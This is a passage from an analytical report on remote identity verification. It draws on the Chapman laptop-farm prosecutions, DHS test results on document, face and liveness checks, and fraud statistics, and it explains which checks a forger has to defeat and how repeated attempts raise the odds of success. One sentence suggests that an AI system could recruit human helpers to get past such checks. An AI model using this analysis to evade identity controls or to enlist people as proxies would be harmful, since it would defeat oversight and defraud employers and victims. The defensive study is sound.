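On a freelance platform, workers open free accounts, advertise their skills and bid for contracts. The platform usually holds the client's money and releases it as the work progresses. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, by the FBI agent David Booth, describes a Californian platform whose users must declare that they do business under their own name. Platforms also often ask for a photograph of the user holding an identity document and a dated, handwritten sign, and the Californian one adds a video check. If the document is genuine, these checks tell the platform who opened the account but not who will do the work.

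The rules for employees are stricter, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, an indictment made public in 2024. Every US employer must complete Form I-9 for each new hire, which means examining the person's documents and judging whether they reasonably appear to be genuine and to relate to that person. Employers can also use E-Verify, a government website that compares the person's details with Homeland Security and Social Security records. E-Verify requires a document with a photograph, but it cannot compare the photograph on a state driving licence with the state's own copy. A licence with a real person's details and an impostor's face may therefore pass both the employer's check and E-Verify. Until August 2023, employers generally had to examine the documents in person, but those that use E-Verify may now do so remotely.

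A background check retrieves the criminal record and other history attached to a name and Social Security number. The applicant supplies the name and number, so an impostor gets the history of the person he is impersonating. In a video interview, the employer sees the applicant's face but seldom has a reliable picture of the real person to compare it with. Around March 2024, a man using a Pennsylvania man's name passed a background check and three video interviews, according to Booth. The company sent him a laptop and a relocation bonus, and dismissed him only after the Pennsylvania man complained.

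### From a stolen name to a company network

In March 2020, a stranger on LinkedIn asked an American, Christina Chapman, to "be the U.S. face" of a company that needed help getting foreign IT workers into American jobs. The indictment covers the next three years. Chapman later pleaded guilty to three charges, including identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, so the outline of the case is no longer in dispute, although no court has tested every detail.

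One worker used the name of a man whom the indictment calls Daniel B. Employers submitted that name to E-Verify three times in October and November 2022, with a New York driving licence and a Social Security card. The worker already had two jobs under the name when a large television network hired him for its streaming service. The background check correctly returned the real Daniel B.'s criminal record, and when employers asked about it, Chapman helped the worker explain it away.

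The network posted a laptop to Chapman's home, which the worker had given as his permanent address. She set it up so that he could use it from abroad while appearing to work in the United States. The network paid him $121,213. At least two of the paycheques went to Chapman, who forged Daniel B.'s signature and deposited them in her own bank account. For 2022 and 2023, employers reported $154,716 in wages to the tax authorities in Daniel B.'s name, although he had earned none of it.

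Prosecutors traced the money further for a worker using the name Weichong C. Between April and July 2022, his employer paid $27,738 into Chapman's bank account in six deposits. She sent all but about $2 of it to an account at a payment firm in New York. The account holder had registered with a Chinese identity document and given an address in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

Some workers also took data. One who called himself Darius W. started at a restaurant chain on 16 October 2023. He went on leave eight days later, saying his father was ill, and never returned. By 9 November he had downloaded large amounts of information from the company's servers.

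### Three networks

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold and rented out accounts in other people's names at hiring platforms and payment firms, and paid people in three US states to host laptops. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both US nationals, hosted laptops and set up shell companies to receive wages. The table compares their networks with Chapman's, using figures from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

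| Helper | Identities | US employers | Money | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 | 309 | Over $17 million in revenue | 102 months, July 2025 |
| Didenko | Up to 871 | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in wages | 60 months, February 2026 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 80 | More than 100 | Over $5 million in revenue | 108 and 92 months, April 2026 |

The rows may overlap. One of Didenko's customers was unhappy with the service in Virginia and had his computer moved to Chapman's house, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*. The totals are also uncertain. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) put the revenue from Chapman's network at at least $6.8 million, well under half the later figure.

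Didenko's 871 identities are linked to only 40 known employers, partly because he sold accounts as well as jobs. CyberScoop reported that he had created more than 2,500 accounts, including ones for email and social media.

In the Wangs' case, an overseas member of the network got into a Californian defence contractor's computer files between January and April 2024 and took technical data covered by military export controls. The employers' legal fees, repairs and other losses came to at least $3 million.

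### Where the same name worked again

The indictment against Chapman lists 107 E-Verify cases under fewer than 30 names. Employers submitted one name, Lee Y., 14 times, and another, JungWoo L., seven times in two days. Some of these submissions may be repeat attempts by one employer, and the indictment does not include E-Verify's responses, so the list can't be used to calculate a false accept rate. But all 107 cases went to one government system, and its operators could have looked for clusters that no single employer would see.

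Tax records held a similar clue. In 2022, several employers reported a total of $486,728 in wages under one stolen name, Asolelei T. A programmer can earn that much honestly, but seldom from several companies at once. Wage reports cover a calendar year, so even an alert tax official might have noticed the pattern only after most of the money had left the country.

Employers also relied on one another's checks. Of the 60 jobs that the indictment lists at companies whose laptops Chapman hosted, 31 came through a staffing company. The company where the person worked might have assumed that the staffing company had verified his identity, much as a server company assumes that a bank has identified a cardholder. A cybersecurity contractor in California took on nine workers from the group in this way.

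But a stolen name alone was not enough to open every account, because each firm wanted its own evidence. Booth describes a Texan, a Black man, whose name was used on documents showing two other men. Employers received a driving licence showing an Asian man, and a payment firm received a Ukrainian passport showing a white man. Anyone who compared the two documents would have known something was wrong, but the employers and the payment firm each saw only one.

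The payment firm could have discovered part of the fraud without outside help. It opened three accounts in the Texan's name between June and October 2023, and the passports for the first two had different photographs but identical signatures.

### Where the workers needed real people

Employers sometimes monitor where a remote worker's computer connects from, and if the worker claims to live in the United States, they typically send the laptop only to a US address. Besides stolen identities, the scheme therefore needed someone in the country to receive the laptops, which Chapman did in Arizona. When agents searched her home in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops, with notes recording the employer and false identity that went with each. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad.

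People with genuine identities also helped the scheme use banks. Chapman was a real customer with a real address, so a stricter check at sign-up would not have kept her out. The Wangs' shell companies had no employees or business, but their bank or payment accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. The companies' owners were also real people, which is roughly what an ownership check establishes.

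On the freelance platforms, some people knowingly rented out their own names. Didenko's files contained photographs of people holding their own documents beside a dated sign, and Booth infers that they were probably willing participants. Some also did video interviews on behalf of Didenko's customers. In these cases the photograph check worked as intended, because the person in the picture owned the document.

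One of Didenko's customers paid $110 for a driving licence and a Social Security number, and Didenko charged him $250 for a payment account in the same name. Hosting the laptop cost $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, more than six times as much as the documents and the account together. That was still cheap compared with a programmer's salary. Over two years Chapman charged $176,850 in fees, about 1 percent of the revenue attributed to her network. The helpers in the Wangs' case received nearly $700,000, or about 14 percent of the revenue in that case.

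Such fees would not discourage a government that needs foreign currency. The risk of discovery mattered more, because each helper lived within reach of US police and knew about many workers. By searching one helper's house, agents could connect dozens of otherwise unconnected employers.

### Which checks caught someone

Workers from Chapman's network tried three times to get contract work at US government agencies. Two of the posts required fingerprints. One worker resigned within two weeks of receiving the instructions, citing a death in the family. The other never supplied his fingerprints or got clearance, although the staffing company that hired him paid him $24,378. Booth describes a similar case in which a worker was on "disability leave" when a staffing company needed his fingerprints for a government contract.

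A fingerprint appointment requires the applicant to appear in person, as the highest US level of identity proofing does, and a worker in China cannot easily do that. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. The requirement would also not stop an American from applying in his own name and passing the work to someone else.

The third attempt failed because of how the worker behaved in meetings. Using the name Dong C., he introduced himself at a staff meeting of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, and then attended several more without speaking. The agency dismissed him within a week.

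Banks could have noticed more. The useful clue was a mismatch between the employee's name and the account holder's, which appeared only after sign-up. One bank let Chapman deposit five cheques in her own account. They were worth $19,260 in all and made out to an Irving B. who did not exist. The bank that had accepted Weichong C.'s wages in 2022 objected to another man's wages in October 2023 and asked him to visit a branch with identification. Chapman told the worker that she was losing her account.

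A payment firm could see more of the scheme than either bank. One account there received about $990,000 from various US companies between January 2021 and October 2023. The workers had spread their jobs over dozens of names but sent much of their pay to the same account. The same pattern appeared at Grab, where He and Loh found that fraudsters with many ordinary accounts reused a few payout accounts.

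Victims sometimes found out before any firm did. The Pennsylvanian received a laptop from a company he had never worked for. Fortune (2025) reported that another victim could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number. The court papers do not show what first led investigators to Chapman, so it is unclear whether any of these warnings exposed her.

### What discovery at one employer did elsewhere

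The General Services Administration dismissed Dong C. on 2 October 2023. The next day, he started another job under the same name. Employers submitted the name to E-Verify again that day and on 22 November, several weeks after agents searched Chapman's house.

Something similar happened with the Pennsylvanian's name. In February 2024, one company recognised the impostor's licence and Social Security card as false. About a month later, an impostor using the name passed a background check and three interviews at a different company. Four other companies submitted the name to E-Verify between January and mid-March. Each employer that detected the fraud protected itself, but the impostor lost only that one application.

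The payment accounts were also closed late. In the Wangs' case, federal agencies seized 29 accounts that held tens of thousands of dollars, although the scheme had earned more than $5 million.

### How the two arguments fare

The hiring checks gave little support to the chokepoint argument. Workers abroad could complete most of them remotely, and a real name with a clean history was often enough to pass. Chapman's network used each identity at an average of four or five employers, which is the easy reuse expected under the opposing argument.

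That reuse mostly stayed within hiring and the resulting tax records. To be paid and to appear to be in the United States, the workers combined a stolen name with Chapman's house and bank account and a third person's payment account. Because they could use different people's details at different gates, they never needed a single false identity that would pass them all, so the earlier calculation about perfectly correlated gates is a poor model of the scheme.

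Such an attacker leaves unexplained links between people. One man's wages went into a woman's account, and dozens of supposed strangers received laptops at the same address. Each firm could verify its own customer perfectly and still miss these links. An AI system that needed someone to receive a laptop might use the same helpers.

### The schemes that never reached court

According to the IRS, an FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea could not succeed without willing Americans. The prosecutions fit that claim, but US police can arrest a helper in Arizona far more easily than a programmer in Dandong. Schemes that used no American helper, or spread their laptops over more homes, would be less likely to appear among the prosecuted cases.

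The court papers also leave out most of the applications that failed, so nobody can use them to estimate how often hiring checks work. They probably cover only a small share of the successful applications too. The Justice Department cites a 2022 government advisory's estimate that North Korean IT workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the networks in the table brought in slightly more than $22 million over several years. Even if the estimate is several times too high, most of these workers have kept their jobs without appearing in any of the three cases.

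## How often remote identity checks fail

Laboratory tests are the best evidence on the second premise of the chokepoint argument, that identity checks stop many false applicants. Court files record impostors who got in, but laboratory staff know beforehand which faces and documents are false, so they can also count the impostors a check turned away. Most of the recent tests cover remote checks, in which customers use a phone to photograph an identity document and their own face.

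The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the largest recent set of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. It tested each part of a remote check separately against two standards, a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. The results appeared under code names, and companies could then say which system was theirs. Most of those that did had performed well, and they supplied much of the published detail. As a result, a bank cannot tell whether a product it is considering failed.

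### Matching faces

Software is now good at comparing a selfie with the portrait on a card. One test of this software used 1,632 volunteers, three smartphone models and genuine state identity cards, according to *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by Paravision, which took part. The test's threshold allowed a system to accept up to 0.05 percent of impostors and reject up to 5 percent of genuine users. Its goals were 0.01 percent and 1 percent, the same as the limits in the US standard.

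Of the 16 systems, 10 met every threshold and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three failed to match more than half of the genuine users. Some had trouble before the comparison because they could not find or crop the portrait on the card.

In the main test, each impostor was another volunteer, who might be forty years older than the cardholder. When the researchers paired people of similar age, sex and race, the median system's false match rate rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept their rates at an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the companies that met the standard goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. That is still a low rate, although an impostor using a sibling's licence would presumably be harder to catch.

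### Validating documents

Document checks did much worse. Microblink (2026), the company with the best result, said the facility used more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, along with thousands of forgeries. The limit for each kind of error was 10 percent, the same as in the US standard.

Five of the seven ID document validation systems accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 percent of forgeries, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document.

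Microblink's system accepted 0.88 percent of forgeries and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine documents. Incode's system rejected 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.79 percent of forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The only other system that met the threshold for forgeries accepted just under 5.7 percent of them but had too many system errors to meet the threshold for reliability.

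The earlier calculations assumed that each gate lets through 10 percent of false applicants. Five of these seven document checks let through more than that, so the assumption was too low for a gate that relies on any one of those five alone.

### Detecting a live person

An active liveness check asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn her head, while a passive check only examines a picture or video. The facility tested both kinds with 645 volunteers and three classes of presentation attack, ranging from printed photographs to expensive methods using special hardware, according to Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026).

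Three of the six active systems stopped enough attacks, but only one of those also accepted enough genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Another of the three, made by Identy.io, stopped every attack but turned away 6 percent of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit.

Of the 12 passive systems, eight accepted enough genuine users, but only Paravision's stopped enough attacks. Paravision said the next-best passive system let through eight times as many attacks as its own. That would be about 14 percent of attacks, twice the limit in the US standard.

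Attacks could still succeed against Identy.io's system despite its perfect score. A system that lets through 1 percent of attacks has about a 5 percent chance of stopping 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). All three classes were presentation attacks, so a good result is no evidence of protection against injection attacks, which bypass the camera.

The table gives the error rates of the best all-round system in each group, as Biometric Update and the companies reported them.

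| Part of the check | Systems tested | Met every threshold | Best system: false accepts | Best system: false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | 16 | 10 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.08% |
| Document validation | 7 | 1 | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Active liveness | 6 | 1 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

### Complete systems

A customer has to pass every part of the check, so the false rejections from each part add up. In an earlier evaluation, DHS combined different companies' document checks, face comparisons and liveness checks in 3,024 ways. The median combination accepted only 46 percent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 percent of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC runs such tests for DHS under contract, and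 the paper promotes independent testing as a service.

Three components that each accept 77 percent of genuine users would together accept about 46 percent (0.77³) if their errors were independent. But one bad component makes every combination that includes it perform badly, and many of the combinations were probably never sold. The 46 percent figure therefore shows how easily a buyer could assemble a bad system, but it is a poor estimate of what a typical bank customer experiences.

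A better estimate comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that dismissed the North Korean worker Dong C. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the GSA recruited people across the United States to try five complete commercial systems on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for the 3,991 people who finished. Participants photographed an identity card and took a selfie for each system, in random order, without learning whether any system had accepted them.

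The researchers gave the systems animal names. They counted a system as unequal if any group's rejection rate fell outside a margin they had calculated around that system's average.

| System | Genuine users rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
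| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, both rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None reported |

Even the best system turned away about one honest person in ten. Fatima and colleagues point out that the alternatives also have drawbacks, since visiting an office is less convenient and questions about a birthdate or Social Security number are easier for a fraudster to answer. Customers who learn that a check has failed can usually try again, which participants in the study had no reason to do. But the results leave out people who gave up partway, who may have found the technology harder to use.

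The study cannot show which system was the most secure. The researchers submitted some known fraudulent applications at random, to make sure suppliers had not tuned their products to favour genuine users, but left the results out of the paper. A system that accepted everybody would have scored perfectly on the published measure. Hedgehog's 53.1 percent might reflect strict checks or bad software, and the study did not separate rejections caused by a blurred card from those caused by a failed liveness check or face comparison.

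### Unequal false rejection

The margins in the GSA study are wide enough to hide large differences. Badger could have rejected 22 percent of one group, against an average of 14.3 percent, and the researchers would still have classed it as equitable. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin, which makes chance differences harder to rule out. Three of the systems that stayed inside their margins came close to the upper limit for this group. The study is therefore good evidence that Dingo treats groups unequally, but weaker evidence that the other systems treat them equally.

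Error rates can vary with age as well as race and skin colour. According to Paravision, DHS found that some active liveness systems in the 2025 rally made more errors with older users. In the face-matching test, a couple of systems had more trouble extracting portraits from the cards of some demographic groups, although most had low failure rates for every group.

A customer's phone and lighting can also affect how often checks fail. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive liveness systems on pictures of 634 volunteers. The manufacturers had set the systems to reject about 1 percent of genuine users. The researchers considered a system acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3 percent of them on each of three smartphones.

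Seven of the nine systems passed in office light when a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture. Four passed when an app took the picture automatically and nobody helped. Only one passed in very dim light. One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66 percent of volunteers photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4 percent of those photographed with a Samsung phone.

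Howard and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that a typical system's false reject rate would rise from 1.4 percent in office light to 2.8 percent with automatic capture and 5.4 percent in dim light. Results varied almost as much between phones as between suppliers, even though all three phones were fairly recent models from large manufacturers.

These causes make retries less useful to honest customers than they would be if each attempt were independent. If the shopkeeper had an independent 10 percent chance of rejection each time, her chance of failing three times in a row would be one in a thousand. But if the software handles her phone's pictures badly, she may keep failing. She then has to find another phone, go to a branch or ask a member of staff to make an exception, and some customers will give up.

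### Forged documents and generative AI

The rally's published results do not separate forgeries made with AI from other forgeries. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, used publicly available image generators to make pictures of identity documents and inspected them as a document examiner would. The pictures looked plausible at first glance, but they did not reproduce the physical traces of real manufacturing, such as the textures left by different printing methods. He concluded that people may overestimate the risk that AI-made documents could pass a forensic examination. He also thinks existing sellers of forgeries make only limited use of generative AI.

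This is one person's judgement of selected examples, and it includes no error rates. It is more reassuring about expert examination than about remote checks, because a bank's software often receives only a phone photograph and might pass a forgery that an examiner with a good image would spot. Image generators are also still improving.

Software that detects forgeries learns from examples, so it may miss a kind of forgery that was not among them. Vinogradov notes that the public sample documents researchers use mostly imitate the design of real cards and neglect their materials and printing. A detector could score well on these samples without learning much about genuine cards.

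A 2025 research competition tested detectors on images the organisers had kept secret. Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving (gradually)* reported that detection had improved since the previous competition but still faced difficulties. Biometric Update also reported that Incode won the part that tested protection against fakes more generally. Incode's system in the rally, however, accepted almost 14 percent of forged documents. The two tests used different fakes, and Incode may have entered different software. Even so, success against one set of forgeries seems to be weak evidence of success against another.

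### Which part an impostor has to fool

Repeated attempts can defeat an identity check even when a single attempt rarely succeeds. Suppose a document check accepts 5.7 percent of forgeries, like the second-best system in the rally, and a liveness check accepts 3.3 percent of false faces, like the best active one. If the two checks are independent, an attacker who has to fool both succeeds in 0.057 × 0.033 = 0.00188 of attempts, or about 0.19 percent. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.00188)¹⁰⁰, or about 17 percent.

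But a live person holding a forged document with his own photograph on it has to fool only the document check, not both. The liveness check should accept him because he is present, and his face matches the portrait. His chance of success is 5.7 percent per attempt, about thirty times higher, which gives him a 44 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. At the 0.88 percent rate of Microblink's system, ten attempts would give him about an 8 percent chance.

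The table shows which part has to fail for different kinds of applicant, ignoring the small chance that another part rejects them by mistake.

| Applicant | Part that has to fail | Error rates in the rally |
|---|---|---|
| Live person with a forged document showing his own face | Document check | 0.88% for Microblink, 13.79% for Incode |
| Live person with someone else's genuine document | Face comparison | 0.02% for Shufti, with people of similar age, sex and race |
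| False image of a real person, with that person's genuine document | Liveness check | 1.7% and 3.3% for the two systems that met every threshold |
| False face with a forged document to match | Document check and liveness check | 0.19% in the example above |
| Live person with his own document, applying on someone else's behalf | None | Accepted like any other genuine user |

A firm that spends more on face comparison because that technology works best may be strengthening the part of the identity check that a forger never has to defeat.

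The table leaves out the risk the forger takes by showing his real face at each attempt. A firm that compares new applicants with earlier ones could notice the same man applying under several names. That would limit his retries and give investigators a picture of him.

### Most rejected applicants may be genuine

Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them (1 percent) use forged documents. The table shows what would happen with the two document checks for which companies published both error rates.

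| Result for 10,000 applicants | Microblink's error rates | Incode's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants rejected | 312 | 59 |
| False applicants rejected | 99 | 86 |
| False applicants accepted | 1 | 14 |
| Genuine share of everyone rejected | 76% | 41% |

With the more secure system, about three quarters of the people rejected are genuine. The system catches 99 of the 100 forgeries, but there are 99 times as many honest applicants as forgers, so even a small error rate among them produces more rejections than the forgers do. If 10 percent of applicants were false instead, genuine people would make up only 22 percent of those rejected.

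At Microblink's error rates, a check would stop 13 more false applicants than at Incode's, but it would also turn away about 250 more honest ones, or roughly 20 for each extra false applicant stopped. A bank that could lose thousands of dollars on a false account might accept that, especially if staff can review the rejected applications, but a company renting out $5 servers probably would not. This is one reason to expect firms to set similar software to different levels of strictness.

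The imbalance can be greater with a complete system. Marmot, the best performer in the GSA study, would reject about 1,040 of the 9,900 genuine applicants. Even if it also rejected every false applicant, genuine applicants would make up 91 percent of those rejected.

Many rejected applicants are therefore honest, and a supplier that counts every rejection as an attempted fraud will exaggerate how much fraud it has stopped. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* criticises the same assumption in American proposals to cut benefit fraud through stricter identity checks. In the shared-refusal scheme described earlier, one bank's rejection would lead every other firm to refuse the applicant. If that bank used the more secure document check above, three out of four people refused everywhere would be honest.

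### Laboratory rates and field rates

A false accept rate is an average over the attacks that the testers chose. Suppose they try ten kinds of forgery equally often, and a product always catches nine and never catches the tenth. Its measured rate is 10 percent, but a forger who learns which kind works will succeed every time until the supplier notices. The same forgery may also work at every firm that uses the product, so their checks can fail together. The 17 percent calculation is a poor guide to an attacker who learns, because it is based on independent attempts.

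Other defences can make a firm safer than the laboratory figures suggest. A bank that also checks the issuing state's records should catch a well-made licence in a nonexistent person's name, and it may notice that the same phone was used to apply under six other names. Fatima and colleagues expect that checking motor vehicle records, where states offer the service, would improve remote verification. Such checks would do less against the North Korean workers' licences, which carried real people's details, unless the bank could also compare the portraits.

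Firms may also run a product with different settings than were tested. In most businesses, almost all applicants are honest, so managers hear more complaints about false rejections than about undetected forgeries. Howard and colleagues warn that a firm whose liveness check rejects too many people in dim light may loosen it for everyone. The check then becomes easier to fool in good light too.

How errors are defined can also change the reported error rate. The FIDO Alliance, in its draft test standard, counts a document check's failure to capture a usable image separately from a false rejection. Howard and colleagues counted a liveness system's failure to give an answer as a rejection. Both kinds of failure keep the customer out, but a supplier could report a lower false reject rate under the first method.

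A firm cannot easily tell from its own records how well its identity check works, because it counts only the fraud it discovers. If a bank finds 20 false accounts among its new customers and misses another 30, it will report less than half of the true number. A bank with worse monitoring might find only 10 and appear to have the better check. Neither bank can calculate a false accept rate, even for the fraud it found, because it would need to know how many false applicants it turned away, and many of the people it rejected were genuine.

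A firm could get a better estimate by submitting known false applications to its own system at random, much as the GSA researchers did with their suppliers, and counting how many passed. Publishing the result could help fraudsters. DHS withheld the document error rates from its earlier evaluation for that reason, although Arun Vemury, who directs its biometric centre, said that they "were quite large". The 2025 rally instead used code names, which showed how badly most document checks had done without identifying them to forgers or customers.

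## Account takeover, borrowed accounts and new-account fraud

Laboratory tests end when the software accepts or rejects an applicant. The chokepoint argument also depends on access staying with the verified person afterwards. If the shopkeeper passes a perfect check on Monday and a thief gets her password on Tuesday, the bank has the right name on file for an account that someone else controls.

### Four ways to obtain verified access

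In new-account fraud, an attacker opens an account under a stolen, forged or invented identity. Sign-up checks are mainly meant to prevent this. In an account takeover, the attacker seizes an account that its rightful owner has already verified. Money mules and other owners may lend, rent out or sell their accounts. A genuine person may also open and run an account on someone else's instructions, as Christina Chapman did for the North Korean workers.

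When someone rents out an account, the bank sees a new phone and new habits because the renter logs in. Those changes don't appear when the account holder acts for someone else, as Chapman did when she deposited the cheques herself.

| | New account in a false identity | Account seized from its owner | Account lent, rented or sold | Genuine person acting for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check it meets | Identity proofing | Authentication at login | Login, with the owner's help | Identity proofing, which the person passes honestly |
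| Cost | Documents and failed attempts, or a few cents where a phone number is enough | Stolen details, or the effort of deceiving the owner | A fee to the owner | A fee or a share of the takings |
| Lifespan | Until monitoring or the impersonated person exposes it | Until the owner notices | Until the firm notices or the owner backs out | Possibly years |
| Spending limits | Usually low at first | The owner's | The owner's | Usually low at first, then normal |
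| What reveals it | Details that recur across applications | A new device, changed contact details, the owner's complaint | A new device, money that passes straight through | Payments that do not fit the person's life or business |

Few firms publish how long false or stolen accounts survive, so the lifespans here are inferences from who would notice the fraud.

Losses give some idea of what each account is worth to a thief. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which compiles reports from banks and card companies, says that criminals used stolen or fake documents to open 21,141 British card accounts in 2025, with losses of £16.1 million, or about £762 per account. They also took over 82,030 existing card accounts, with losses of £37.8 million, or about £461 each.

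Thieves therefore made more from a new card than from one they had taken over, even though new customers often start with lower limits. One likely reason is that the owner of an existing card sees the payments, while the victim of new-account fraud may not know that the card exists. Thieves who got into someone's internet banking took much more, about £5,500 on average, presumably because they could transfer the owner's savings.

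### What the fraud statistics count

UK Finance counts cards and accounts that lost money, so a person with two defrauded cards is counted twice and a failed attempt is not counted. Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a database where nearly 800 member firms, including retailers, insurers and phone companies, log suspected fraud. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports a record 444,000 cases in 2025, and its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 220,000 in the first half of 2026.

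The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects reports from consumers and nearly 180 other sources. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* breaks down the FTC's identity theft figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives totals for complaints made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) gives the losses from identity theft, and Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives those from account takeover. *2026 Identity Fraud Study* (Sando, 2026) estimates the number of victims from a survey of 5,010 American adults by the research firm Javelin.

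| Source and period | What one case is | False identities | Takeovers | Money mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, 2025 | A card or account that lost money | 21,141 card accounts | 82,030 card accounts and 37,646 cases of remote banking fraud | 12,438 "disrupted" |
| Cifas, 2025 | A case recorded by a member firm | Over 242,000 | Over 78,000 | Over 22,000 |
| Cifas, January to June 2026 | A case recorded by a member firm | Nearly 130,000 | Nearly 40,000 | Over 13,000 |
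| FTC, 2025 | A report, often from a consumer | 597,770 credit card reports, including takeovers | Included with false identities | – |
| FBI, 2025 | A complaint | 31,675 for identity theft, with losses over $185 million | Losses of $359.7 million | – |
| Sando, 2025 | An estimated victim | 5.4 million | 6 million | – |

Adding these figures would count many crimes more than once. The FBI passes its complaints to the FTC, as the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) explains, and a British bank can report the same case to both UK Finance and Cifas. The FTC's own categories also overlap. The seven types of identity theft that Experian lists add up to about 1.59 million reports, but the FTC received only 1.36 million.

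A thief who controls someone's email or phone account can also use it to open others. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) found 158 people who had suffered both a takeover and new-account fraud. When the stolen money then passes through a mule's account, the mule may become a third case.

The American totals are too low because most victims never complain. The FTC cites research in which 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

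Synthetic identities combine real and made-up details into a person who does not exist. They are even harder to count because nobody receives an unexpected bill and reports it, so a lender may write off the debt as an ordinary customer's failure to pay. Cifas says it is increasingly concerned about synthetic identities but gives no separate figure for them in its half-year announcement.

### Why better proofing makes verified accounts more valuable

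An attacker who needs an account normally chooses the cheapest way to get one. Suppose a usable false identity costs $500, as in the earlier example, and renting someone's verified account costs $700. The attacker uses false identities. A better check that halves the pass rate raises the cost of a false identity to $1,000, so the attacker rents instead and pays only 40 percent more than before. If renting cost $300, the attacker would already be doing it, and the better check would make no difference.

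More demand for rented accounts should also raise their price, giving more owners a reason to offer them. Takeovers should become more attractive for the same reason. If this is right, takeovers and rentals will grow relative to new-account fraud as sign-up checks improve.

Cifas sees such a shift in its figures for 2025, when identity fraud fell by 3 percent and takeovers rose by 6 percent. But identity fraud involving bank accounts, where one would expect the strictest checks, rose by 10 percent to more than 63,000 cases. In the first half of 2026, identity fraud rose by 9 percent overall and takeovers by only 5 percent.

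The longer record for British cards fits the prediction somewhat better. UK Finance recorded 1.9 takeovers for every fraudulent new card account in 2016, 5.8 in 2023 and 3.9 in 2025. Both types of fraud fell in 2025, so the drop in takeovers did not come from thieves switching back to fraudulent applications.

American evidence is mixed too. Sando estimated that the number of new-account fraud victims rose by 31 percent in 2025, compared with 18 percent for takeover victims. But the estimate of 5.4 million new-account victims would be based on only about 100 people in the survey. If the previous year's survey was the same size, chance could explain the whole 31 percent increase. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) gives a 37 percent rise in the rate of suspected takeovers, but TransUnion sells fraud detection, and some suspected takeovers may just be customers using new phones.

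None of these sources compares firms that tightened their checks with firms that did not, so they cannot show what caused the changes. Black-market listings are more direct evidence that criminals value verified accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes sellers who list TikTok accounts separately if they have passed China's real-name check. Other sellers charge up to €300 for agencies' advertising accounts, which Google's systems supposedly treat as more trustworthy than a new customer's.

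### Money mules and other willing owners

A money mule's account has a real owner and often years of ordinary salary payments and grocery bills. Cifas recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69 percent more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57 percent of cases, and people under 21 for 17 percent. Recruiters find mules through fake jobs and "business opportunities" on social media. Some recruiters overpay someone selling online and then typically ask them to send the difference to another account, so the seller may not realise they are acting as a mule.

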